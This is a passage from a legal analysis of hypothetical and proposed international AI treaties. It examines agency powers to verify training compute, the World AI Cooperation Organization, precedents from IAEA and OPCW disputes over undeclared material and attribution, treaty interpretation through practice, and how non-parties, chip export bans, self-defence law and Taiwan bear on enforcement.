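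Interviews are useful because inspectors often need someone to explain a log, but it is less clear that they are necessary. The IAEA's statute expressly gives its inspectors access to people whose work involves safeguarded material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a site's staff in the presence of the host state's representatives. Norway could reasonably argue that states grant this power expressly when they want inspectors to have it. On the broad reading, Norway should at least not prevent its engineers from talking, while on the narrow reading, inspectors may speak to anyone who is willing. On either reading, the agency cannot punish an engineer who refuses, because that would require a Norwegian law.

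The agency could measure how much compute a run has used without being able to halt it, so a power to halt runs fails both Hackworth's test and the 1949 majority's. The 1962 presumption does not help, because it requires the action to serve a stated purpose and the agency's only stated purpose is verification. Even the IAEA's board has no written power to shut down a state's own plant. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the board can call on it to remedy the breach, report it to the Security Council, withdraw the IAEA's help and ask for the return of materials supplied through the IAEA.

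The agency's lawyers might reply that a finding is worthless if the company can finish the run while diplomats discuss it. In that case, Norway should stop the run itself, because it has promised to respect the cap. At most, the agency could plausibly require the company to preserve its logs, and perhaps to pause the run for a few minutes while inspectors take a reading, because it could not verify the run without that evidence.

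Adding to the preamble that the treaty's aim was "to prevent the loss of human control over AI" would slightly widen the broad reading and make it easier for the agency to justify publishing its findings or warning other governments. But the agency probably still could not order a run to stop. The WHO had a far broader objective and could not even request an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. Judges would also be slow to presume that states had given up such a sensitive right without saying so in writing. Germany lost the *Wimbledon* case because the treaty's words were plain, whereas this clause does not mention stopping a run.

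An agency's power to do something does not always oblige states to allow it. The agency would have an implied power to request logs on almost any reading of the clause, but a state such as Norway would be obliged to produce them only if a judge found that duty in the same clause. A judge probably would, because a party that has agreed to verification must carry out its promise in good faith and cannot make verification impossible. For more intrusive measures, however, the absence of an express duty would count heavily against the agency.

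The drafters could avoid most of these arguments. Article III of the September 2025 *If Anyone Builds It* draft creates the agency to implement the whole treaty, including its provisions for "international verification of compliance". This mandate is much broader than three words about compute, because the parties must also comply with limits on research, and the draft expressly provides for challenge inspections and pauses. However, a judge may conclude that the drafters deliberately omitted any power not on a long list. The drafters could add that the agency also has the powers it needs to carry out the listed ones, which would write Hackworth's test into the treaty, and state separately that only the parties can grant a power to stop runs.

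### The World AI Cooperation Organization

No state has ratified a treaty like the one in this example, but 38 have signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

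The organisation has perhaps two of the three ratifications it needs. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China's foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to do so, according to Yicai (2026). Russia's prime minister then signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the ratification documents, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The accounting website Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November as the day the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree. The date probably refers to the decree, since no third government appears to have announced a ratification.

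According to Magliveras's article-by-article commentary, Article 2 directs the organisation to make AI available to all with a "human-centric approach", expand international cooperation, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address AI's risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI and lists its functions. It would match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help countries build skills, coordinate their strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and encourage research and open-source development. It would also promote global governance in line with the UN's work and cooperate with other organisations.

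Its Council, on which every member sits, makes decisions. A quorum is two-thirds of the members. The Council must first try for consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision if all 29 original signatories joined, but it would take 14, because the quorum would be 20 and 13 is only 65% of that.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if exactly a quorum attends and all vote |
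|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras also warns that with three members a single vote in favour could be enough. That would be true only if the other member present abstained and the Council followed the usual practice of not counting abstentions as votes. Abstentions would lower the other figures too. If ten of twenty members abstained, seven votes would be enough. Magliveras's underlying worry, that the body could begin as little more than a deal between two governments, is sound, because China and Russia could form a quorum and take decisions without the third member.

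An organisation cannot create its own powers, so its members could not give it a power to inspect by majority vote. That power would have to come from the agreement, where the best basis for it is the purpose of addressing AI's risks collectively. The International Court of Justice said in 1962 that action appropriate to an organisation's stated purposes is presumed to be within its powers. Under that presumption, the purpose would cover many activities, such as a study of dangerous capabilities, a register of incidents that members report, or a visit by experts to a data centre whose government had invited them.

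Hackworth's test would not support an implied power of compulsory inspection, because none of the functions that Magliveras lists is a power to check on members. The 1949 majority would imply powers essential to the organisation's duties, but it can match suppliers with buyers, train engineers and coordinate standards without compulsory inspections. The strongest counter-argument is that a body which coordinates standards must be able to learn whether members meet them, but it could ask them or offer a certificate to those that volunteer for a check. Under the 1996 opinion, a court would consider the organisation's speciality, which is cooperation and excludes military AI altogether.

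Its founders describe it the same way. China's foreign ministry spokesman spoke in November of practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. Zhao Leji, the chairman of the legislature, said the agreement would help build political trust and policy consensus, according to Báo Mới's *Ủy ban Thường vụ Nhân đại Toàn quốc Trung Quốc thông qua*. These statements may not be sincere, but they would make it difficult for China to argue later that it or Brazil had agreed to inspections.

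Magliveras also raises the possibility that the organisation might issue binding principles and guidelines on AI without another treaty. The principle of attributed powers makes this doubtful. The WHO can adopt binding regulations because its constitution expressly allows it, and coordinating rules and building consensus are much weaker powers than imposing rules. The Council could adopt principles and call them binding, but a member that disagreed would have a strong case for ignoring them.

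Members could still turn the organisation into an inspectorate. They could amend the agreement, or a few of them could confer the power by a separate treaty, as the four powers did with Italy's colonies. The organisation would then have to show that it could accept the task, which would be easier if the treaty covered only civilian data centres and the visits took place at members' request. Its finances would need attention first, because Article 9 lets it take money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its work. That is a reasonable way to fund training courses, but companies that run data centres should not fund their own inspectors.

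## Disputes over whether a body went beyond its treaty

If the council of the World AI Cooperation Organization voted to inspect data centres, any member could object that the organisation had gone beyond its powers (*ultra vires*). Governments have already made this objection to the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, and in 2025 the WHO's members added a clause to a new treaty to prevent it. No court has ruled on any of these disputes.

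### Nuclear material that a state has not declared

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors are clearly allowed to check that a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct. The dispute is over whether they may also check that it is complete, by looking for material the state left out. An AI agency would face the same dispute the first time it suspected a party of hiding chips.

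The agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which lawyers call INFCIRC/153. Four of its paragraphs matter most here:

- *Paragraph 1.* The state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" under its control, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that it does not divert any to nuclear weapons.
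- *Paragraph 2.* The IAEA has a "right and obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied" to all this material.
- *Paragraph 73.* The IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers that the information it has from the state and from routine inspections "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities".
- *Paragraph 77.* The two sides must first consult, and inspectors may then visit additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses and the IAEA's board decides that access is "essential and urgent", the board can call on it under paragraph 18 to give access without delay.

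The first two paragraphs are very broad, but the model gives inspectors few means of finding anything hidden, because paragraph 76 confines routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. For about twenty years the IAEA worked almost entirely within those limits. Iraq took advantage of this at its Tuwaitha research centre, where inspectors visited three declared facilities while scientists in other buildings separated plutonium and experimented with enriching uranium, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). The IAEA learned how far the programme had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave it much wider powers in Iraq.

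The board then began to ask for more verification. In September 1991 it told the Director General, Hans Blix, to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections, but expected to use them only "on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues report that Pakistan reminded the board that safeguards agreements were voluntary and that any change would need each state's agreement. Germany and Belgium complained that the decision left out information from other governments, which Blix had wanted to use.

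North Korea soon tested the board's position. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in one operation, but samples from its plant pointed to several operations. American satellite images then showed two undeclared structures nearby that looked like stores for radioactive waste. The waste would help show how much plutonium the plant had produced, so the IAEA did not have to claim that North Korea was hiding plutonium there. North Korea called the structures military sites and refused access.

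Blix asked for a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77. The IAEA had carried out only one before, at Romania's request, after the country's new authorities discovered secret research by the old regime, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). On 25 February 1993 the board decided, without a vote, that access to the North Korean sites was essential and urgent. North Korea refused again and gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the board found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material, and reported the country to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. Talks with the United States led in 1994 to a freeze of the declared plants, and inspectors never examined the two sites.

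The board's decision therefore gave the IAEA legal grounds to treat the refusal as non-compliance and report it, but no means of getting inspectors into the site.

### Two readings of the word "all"

Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, argues for the IAEA's reading. She was one of its lawyers until 2013, so she is partly defending her own work, but her argument is strong. The agreements cover "all" material, which includes plutonium that a state hides. When governments drafted the model agreement in 1970 and 1971, they considered and rejected a proposal that inspections should deal "solely with the material reported upon by the State concerned".

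Rockwood adds that the board asked for checks on completeness in South Africa and North Korea before anyone had drafted the Additional Protocol. In her view, the protocol gave inspectors better tools for checks they already had the authority to make.

Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, argued the opposite during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In a 2013 post on the blog Arms Control Law, *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate*, he criticised the IAEA for citing its own board as authority. The board had 35 of the IAEA's 162 member states, and the statute gave it no special power to interpret safeguards agreements. Each agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and one state, and one party to a treaty cannot decide its meaning alone.

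Joyner also doubted that the board had said what the IAEA claimed. In 1995 the board approved its chairman's summary, which stated that the safeguards system "should be designed" to verify completeness. The board accepted this only as the view of a "broad majority", and the same passage mentioned "complementary authority to be conferred by the States involved". Joyner took that to mean the Additional Protocol. Iran had no protocol in force, so he concluded that the IAEA could check only what Iran had declared, and that Iran was in full compliance. According to Ford's *"All" materials means all materials* (2012), Joyner had, in an earlier exchange, called the completeness standard *ultra vires* and thought it "irrelevant" whether Iran had undeclared material.

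Joyner is right that the 35 governments on the IAEA's board cannot change an agreement by announcing what it means. But the IAEA does not need the board's support if paragraph 2 already covers hidden material, and the paragraph is hard to read any other way. On Joyner's reading, a state could keep plutonium from inspectors by not declaring it, which would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

His argument is stronger on access. Under paragraph 77, inspectors need the state's agreement or the board's intervention to visit an undeclared site, so a right to verify completeness does not let them go wherever they like. Rosenthal and colleagues, who favour stronger safeguards, admit that the IAEA's neglect of undeclared material before 1991 was partly due to the text.

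No tribunal has chosen between the two readings, but the IAEA has acted on its own reading for more than thirty years. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, likewise describes these agreements as empowering the IAEA to detect undeclared activities.

### Russia and the State-level concept

Russia has objected more to how the IAEA searches for hidden material than to the search itself. Under its "State-level concept", the IAEA plans inspections for a country as a whole instead of plant by plant. It combines its own findings with satellite images, trade data and, in a few cases, information from other governments. This can mean fewer inspections. Rockwood explains that if the IAEA is confident a country has no secret plant for extracting plutonium, it can inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times.

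Russia had supported the earlier reforms, but from 2012 it challenged the concept, arguing that governments with an interest in the outcome could mislead the IAEA and that the secretariat would end up making political judgements. Some states also complained that the secretariat was applying the concept without the approval of the board or the General Conference. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, thought the IAEA had to answer these questions. He also pointed out that Russia had itself given the IAEA information about South Africa's weapons work and, in 2002, information about Iraq that helped show American allegations were wrong.

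In September 2013 the board "took note" of a report on the concept, a phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval. The Russian Mission to the UN was still asking for a fuller report in 2025. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at the NPT's 2026 review conference, the Russian delegate called the approach "merely an experiment" until the board had considered such a report and taken a decision. He also insisted that the Additional Protocol must remain voluntary.

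Joyner thinks the board cannot settle what the IAEA may do, while Russia thinks the secretariat may not apply the concept without the board's approval. Russia would have a strong case if the concept gave inspectors access that a state had never accepted. But if it only changes the order in which the IAEA uses its existing rights, such as which plant inspectors visit first, that is ordinary management and the secretariat should not need a vote. The secretariat has kept using the concept, and Russia cannot resist by refusing inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it does not have one.

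### Saying who used chemical weapons

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria, which began work in 2014, had no mandate to say who had used chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW body to identify those responsible. The joint body blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed its renewal, and it closed that November.

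Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW's conference of all parties, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury that March, the conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In other countries, the OPCW may help identify the perpetrators if the state where the attack took place asks.

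Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not give the OPCW the task of assigning blame, and that adding this function required an amendment. It said states had gone to the Security Council in 2015 because the power belonged there. The choice of procedure decided the outcome, because Russia could have blocked an amendment alone. An amendment of this kind requires a majority of all parties and fails if any party votes against it, while an ordinary decision requires only two-thirds of the states present and voting, which was 71 of the 106 that voted for or against.

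The supporters relied on Article VIII, which gives the OPCW the task of ensuring that states carry out the convention, including its provisions for "international verification of compliance". The article also allows the conference to consider any matter within the convention's scope and take the measures necessary to ensure compliance. The supporters' best text was in an annex on investigations of alleged use, which requires inspectors to report any information they collect that "might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". The 2018 decision drew on this language when it directed the secretariat to report all information potentially relevant to the weapons' origin.

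The decision still goes further than the annex. The annex requires inspectors to report evidence of origin if they happen to find it, whereas the decision employs a team to look for it, and knowing where a shell came from is not quite the same as knowing who fired it. Some critics of the IAEA similarly accepted that inspectors may follow up signs of undeclared material but denied that they may look for such signs. Rockwood answered that people who do not look for something are unlikely to find it. The same argument applies to the OPCW, which must verify compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons and can't do so very well if it can't ask who used them.

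Russia and China tried again in November 2018, proposing a group to examine whether the decision was lawful, and lost by 82 votes to 30. The conference then voted 99 to 27 to approve a budget that included the new team, and Russia said it would not pay for it.

In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Such a finding is not a judgment and does not by itself impose obligations, but the conference relied on the team's work when it suspended Syria's right to vote in April 2021. The Syrian government had refused to admit the team, and Russia protected Syria from harsher measures in the Security Council. The power also has practical limits. According to *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into Russia's alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine.

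### The disclaimer in the Pandemic Agreement

While governments were negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement, opponents in several countries claimed that it would let the WHO order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. In Britain, more than 150,000 people signed a petition for a referendum on it. No draft of the agreement gave the WHO these powers. The fear had some basis, though, because in the parallel talks on the Health Regulations some governments had proposed that states commit to following the WHO's recommendations, which other governments rejected.

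The agreement contains a clause written to address these opponents' concerns. Under the clause, nothing in the agreement gives the secretariat or the Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a party's laws or policies, or to require parties to take specific actions. The clause names the actions that had worried people most: banning or accepting travellers, vaccination mandates, treatments and tests, and lockdowns.

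The secretariat had no power to close borders, so the clause took nothing away from it. The clause does have some legal effect, because it would stop a future Director-General from claiming that such a power was implied, and would make it very hard to claim that one had developed through practice.

The clause is narrower than it sounds. It applies to the secretariat and does not release governments from their own promises under the agreement, such as those on pandemic planning. It does not mention the conference of the parties, which will take the main decisions. It also covers only this agreement, so it does not affect the health assembly's separate power to adopt regulations under the WHO's constitution.

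The clause only partly achieved its political purpose. In committee, 124 states voted for the agreement and none against, but 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland, Slovakia, Israel, Russia and Iran. Italy's health minister explained the abstention as a defence of national sovereignty, which the clause was meant to protect. The clause may still have helped the states that voted in favour defend their votes at home.

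### Who decides

An international body is usually the first to decide whether it has a power, and it does so by using it. The ICJ accepted this practice for UN organs in 1962. The IAEA's secretariat and board did the same when dealing with North Korea, as did the OPCW's conference by vote in 2018. A vote settles what the organisation will do next, but the majority may be wrong about the law.

Some treaties let a state take such a dispute to arbitration. Under paragraphs 20 to 22 of the IAEA's model agreement, the two sides must consult if either asks, and the state can bring the question to the board. Either side can then demand arbitration. Each names one arbitrator, those two choose a chairman, and the ruling binds both sides. If an appointment is not made within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the ICJ to make it. Iran could have used this procedure to test Joyner's argument,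 but it does not appear to have done so.

Arbitrators may not review a finding by the IAEA's board that the agency cannot verify a state's compliance. The board can also demand urgent access during a dispute. These rules keep a state from using a lawsuit to gain time, but they also mean that no judge can review the board's most serious decision.

The IAEA and the OPCW can request an advisory opinion from the ICJ if the UN General Assembly authorises it. But the request must come from one of the organisation's own organs, and a majority that has just won a vote has little reason to make one. Russia could not have obtained an opinion on the 2018 decision on its own.

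When an organisation asks the ICJ whether it has followed its treaty, the answer can change what it does. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (now the IMO) had to include at least eight of the "largest ship-owning nations" in its safety committee. In 1959 its assembly did not elect Liberia and Panama, which had the third- and eighth-largest registered fleets, because foreigners owned most of the ships. The ICJ advised in 1960 that the committee's composition breached the organisation's founding convention, and the assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one. An AI treaty that reserved seats for the "largest computing nations" could face a similar dispute over whether an American company's data centre in Norway counts towards Norway's total or America's.

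States that lose the legal argument can still refuse to pay. The Soviet Union and France kept withholding their shares of the UN's peacekeeping costs even after the ICJ's 1962 opinion. Under the Charter, a member two years behind with its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held almost its whole 1964 session without voting, and in August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty. The opinion stood, but nobody enforced it against the two states, both permanent members of the Security Council.

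A state's last resort is to leave, which works best when the organisation needs that state. Chip-making countries could seriously harm an AI agency by withholding money or leaving, while Norway could do little more than object.

### How practice can change a treaty's meaning

Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later practice in applying a treaty that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". A body that repeatedly does something without objection may therefore gain a firmer right to do it.

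The best-known example is the Security Council's treatment of abstentions. The Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members" for the Council's important decisions, which would naturally mean that all five must vote in favour. From its early years, however, the Council treated resolutions as adopted even if a permanent member abstained. South Africa challenged a resolution on this ground in the case over its presence in Namibia, and in 1971 the ICJ held that UN members had generally accepted the practice.

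The agreement must include the state that the practice would bind. In a case over Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, Australia relied on International Whaling Commission resolutions that encouraged non-lethal research. The ICJ held in 2014 that resolutions passed without Japan's support could not establish the agreement of the parties. By the same reasoning, the OPCW's vote of 82 to 24 could not change the meaning of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the decision is lawful only if the convention already allowed it.

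The IAEA's practice also gives Joyner an argument that does not depend on the board's records. For two decades the agency checked little except declared material, and *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* confirms that some people believed inspectors had no other role. This might suggest that the parties had agreed on a narrow meaning. Rockwood replies that the IAEA worked this way for practical reasons and that the law never required it. Her answer is convincing, because failing to use a power is not the same as agreeing that it does not exist.

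Since 1991 practice has favoured the IAEA, though each state's agreement has to be established separately. In the comments on Joyner's post, Tom Coppen of Utrecht University pointed out that Iran had cited the board's records when interpreting its own agreement, and asked whether states had acquiesced in the board's role. Joyner replied that governments which relied on the board had received poor legal advice. He may be right, but a state usually cannot escape the effect of its conduct by blaming its lawyers, just as Thailand could not by blaming minor officials in the temple case.

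The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that the parties' practice in applying a treaty can narrow or widen its possible interpretations, but that states have not generally recognised practice as a way of amending a treaty. Suppose an AI treaty caps "training compute" without defining it, and for eight years every party's reports include the compute a model uses to generate its own training examples. A judge would probably accept that meaning. If India had objected in writing each year, the practice would not bind India. Eight years of unopposed visits would not turn a power to count FLOP into a power to license, because the words "verify training compute" cannot be read to include licensing.

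### What drafters of an AI treaty could write

Drafters could avoid a repeat of the IAEA's dispute by expressly requiring the agency to verify that declarations are "correct and complete" and to look for undeclared chip clusters. That duty is easy to write down but may be impossible to carry out. Blix conceded that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a country had no undeclared nuclear activities, and chips are harder to find than reactors. The MIRI drafts allow up to 16 H100s outside declared or monitored facilities. At full power, 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles, so no satellite or electricity meter would reliably reveal them.

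A treaty could require states to declare clusters above one threshold, and require the agency to give assurance that nothing is missing only above a higher one. The agency would have a reasonable chance of noticing an undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips, which would draw about 700 kilowatts before cooling. The drawback is that everyone would know how large a cluster a cheat could hope to hide. The treaty would also need to give inspectors enough access to fulfil the agency's duty. Otherwise the agency would be in the IAEA's position, with a broad task and limited powers to carry it out. Every extra right of access will lead some states not to ratify, as the 45 or so states that stopped short of the Additional Protocol suggest.

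The treaty should also settle which information the agency may use. The agency could start with public sources. Krawec (2026) points out in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that a database of company announcements, patents and chip shipments needs no consent from states or developers. The IAEA already runs such a system for nuclear news and updates it twice a day. But Krawec thinks a list of the hardware in each data centre would require a body with the power to compel developers to report.

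Intelligence from other governments is more valuable and more controversial. Kondratenkov wants the IAEA to rely only on information that it is prepared to defend in open debate. For AI, that rule would protect China and the United States from each other's fabrications, but it would also discourage both from sharing anything that might expose a spy. A workable compromise would let the agency ask questions based on secret information, but require some evidence of its own before it demanded entry.

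The September 2025 MIRI draft contains the phrase that the OPCW's supporters relied on, "international verification of compliance". If the weights of a powerful model appeared online and experts concluded that it was trained with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's cap, the agency could investigate. But governments would be left to argue, as they did in 2018, over whether its mandate allowed it to name the culprit. Adding "and identify those responsible" would settle the question, but it might also end the negotiations, since the United States and China would be agreeing in advance to public accusations against their own companies or armed forces. If the agency reported only facts and left the blame to a council where both countries had a veto, the council would probably never name either of them.

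A disclaimer like the WHO's would change little in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, where the international body would have no power over national decisions anyway. It could reassure legislators who had heard that foreign officials would control their country's AI. It would seriously weaken either MIRI draft, because a Director-General with no authority to require specific actions could not cut a compute cap in an emergency. Drafters could instead exclude only particular powers, such as reading users' conversations or regulating what a model may say. Lawyers would then argue that the secretariat had every power not listed, unless the clause said the list was incomplete.

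Finally, the treaty has to say who interprets it. The IAEA's arbitration clause would be too slow for computing. If each side let its 30 days run out, the tribunal would take two months to form, and in that time 1,000 H100s at full speed could perform about 5×10^24 operations, five times the cap in the MIRI drafts. Requiring the state to admit inspectors first and argue later would avoid this delay, but if the state then won, the inspectors would already have read the company's code. It would be better for the state to stop the run and seal the logs at once, and for the arbitrators to have ten days to decide whether inspectors may open them.

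The parties could also keep the power of interpretation for themselves. Joyner mentions that the World Trade Organization's founding agreement expressly provides for this. Three-quarters of its members can adopt a binding interpretation, but they may not use it to get around the rules on amendment. Under the same rule, 75 governments in an AI agency with 100 parties could settle the meaning of "training compute" even if the United States and China both disagreed. Those two would probably insist on a veto, and either could then keep the meaning unsettled.

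## States that have not joined, and the Security Council

Merovia, the hypothetical state that never ratified the AI treaty, could lawfully start a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's cap. If its 20,000 chips are H100s, the run would take about six days at full speed. Scher and colleagues are very concerned about such outsiders. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The parties would therefore want leverage over states that stay out, which they could gain by refusing to sell chips, threatening force or going to the UN Security Council.

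### What a treaty can ask of an outsider

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". A third state is any non-party. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on a duty only if the parties meant the treaty to impose it and the non-party "expressly accepts that obligation in writing".

A treaty can more easily give rights to states that have not joined than impose obligations on them, because Article 36 presumes that a state agrees to a benefit until it indicates otherwise. A state that uses such a right must respect the conditions attached to it. An AI treaty could therefore promise every country, including those that have not signed, warnings about dangerous incidents on condition that governments keep them confidential.

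The Permanent Court of International Justice applied the rule on duties against a great power in 1932. Treaties of 1815 had left small areas of France near Geneva outside the French customs line, so that the city could buy food there duty-free. The Treaty of Versailles, to which Switzerland was not a party, declared these arrangements out of date. In a note of May 1919 the Swiss government had accepted another part of the same article, on a neutral zone in Savoy, but reserved its position on the customs zones. France moved its customs posts to the border anyway. The judges held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and told France to move the posts back by 1 January 1934. If Merovia agreed in writing to declare its chips but refused inspections, a court would probably hold it to that promise but not require it to admit inspectors.

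A treaty rule can still bind states that have not joined the treaty if it becomes customary law. The Seabed Authority's supporters make this argument against the American mining permits. A cap on training compute is far from becoming customary law, because the leading AI countries routinely exceed 10^24 FLOP and none of them treats this as unlawful.

Non-members may also have to accept the agency's legal existence. In the Bernadotte case of 1949, Israel was not yet a UN member, but the ICJ held that fifty states, the vast majority at the time, could create a body whose legal personality non-members had to recognise. An AI agency with enough member states might therefore be able to claim compensation if Merovian police assaulted its staff, but it still could not inspect Merovia.

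### Refusing to sell

Article I of the September 2025 draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website provides that only parties may "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This rule does not legally bind Merovia, which owns its chips under its own law. Other governments cannot end that ownership by agreeing among themselves.

Article VI has a much stronger legal basis because it regulates what the parties themselves may sell. It sets a presumption of denial for exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Other advanced chips may go to non-parties only if the agency authorises and tracks the sale. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops. It does not specify whether the rule covers chips inside finished products. If the rule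 does, the agency would decide whether Merovians could import phones.

States may generally choose their trading partners. In 1986 the ICJ held that American economic pressure on Nicaragua, including a 90% cut in its sugar quota and a trade embargo, did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But it also found that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. An exporting state that stopped chip sales to Merovia would therefore have to check its own trade agreements. World Trade Organization rules also restrict export bans, with an exception for essential security interests, and governments still dispute the limits of that exception.

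A refusal to sell would also be slow to work, because old chips could still exceed a cap set far below the frontier. Merovia's 20,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP every 14 hours for as long as they kept running. Belfield argues that chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile them and stay competitive, which is right for a company at the frontier but would not help enforce such a cap.

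### Threatening force

The September draft also allows "Protective Actions" against both parties and non-parties, including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a state must first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state must publish its reasons.

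The trigger is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft's definitions make this broad, because any unauthorised run above the limits "shall be assumed" to have that aim. If Merovia trained a weather model using 10^25 FLOP, the run would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though Merovia never agreed to the limit or to the assumption.

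The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself against an imminent attack. The usual test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run is not an armed attack, and it would be hard to show that one was about to lead to an attack.

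Israel made a similar argument in June 1981, after its aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq. It said that the reactor would have produced material for bombs and that striking it after it had started up would have spread radiation over Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. When Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, hardly any government protested. States therefore do not always defend the rule, but their silence after one raid does not establish a general right to bomb data centres.

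MIRI's researchers could reply that the law of self-defence assumes a victim who survives the first attack, and that nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence. If they are right about the danger, this is a serious criticism of the law, but it does not change who has to be convinced. The draft lets each party act on its own judgement and has the agency's council review the action afterwards. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other treaty, so the parties could not agree to a wider right to use force than the Charter allows.

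Strikes on a party would raise a different question, because that state, unlike one that had not joined, would have consented in advance. In a similar arrangement, the African Union's founding act of 2000 gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such advance consent would be enough without the Security Council's approval.

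### Taiwan

Taiwan would be a problem for an AI treaty before any state that refused to join became one. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, but few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and it could not join a UN-style treaty over China's objection.

The IAEA faced this difficulty with Taiwan in 1971. Taiwan, as the Republic of China, had ratified the NPT and belonged to the IAEA. In October the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and on 9 December the IAEA's board did the same. Three days earlier, Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA had signed a three-way safeguards agreement, and inspectors have worked under it since. The IAEA calls its relations with the island's authorities non-governmental. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol, which it could not sign in the ordinary way.

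The IAEA inspects Taiwan, which is not a member and which most of its members do not regard as a state. Taiwan consented to inspections in writing, but much of the pressure to honour that consent has come from the United States, its main nuclear supplier and protector. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, fled to the United States with information about a secret nuclear weapons programme in Taiwan. The US government then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor at the centre of the programme.

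Fisheries treaties offer a more routine model. The convention on tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules in a separate written document. Taiwan did so and takes part as Chinese Taipei, alongside China.

Either method could bring inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories. Without one, the September draft would work badly, because its agency must monitor every plant that makes AI chips and production must stop wherever monitoring is not possible. If Taiwan counted as a non-party, the parties would also face a presumption against selling it chipmaking machines. If China ratified and claimed that its ratification covered Taiwan, it would expect to host any inspection there, and Taiwan would refuse. The November draft would also give China a veto over the body that sends the inspectors.

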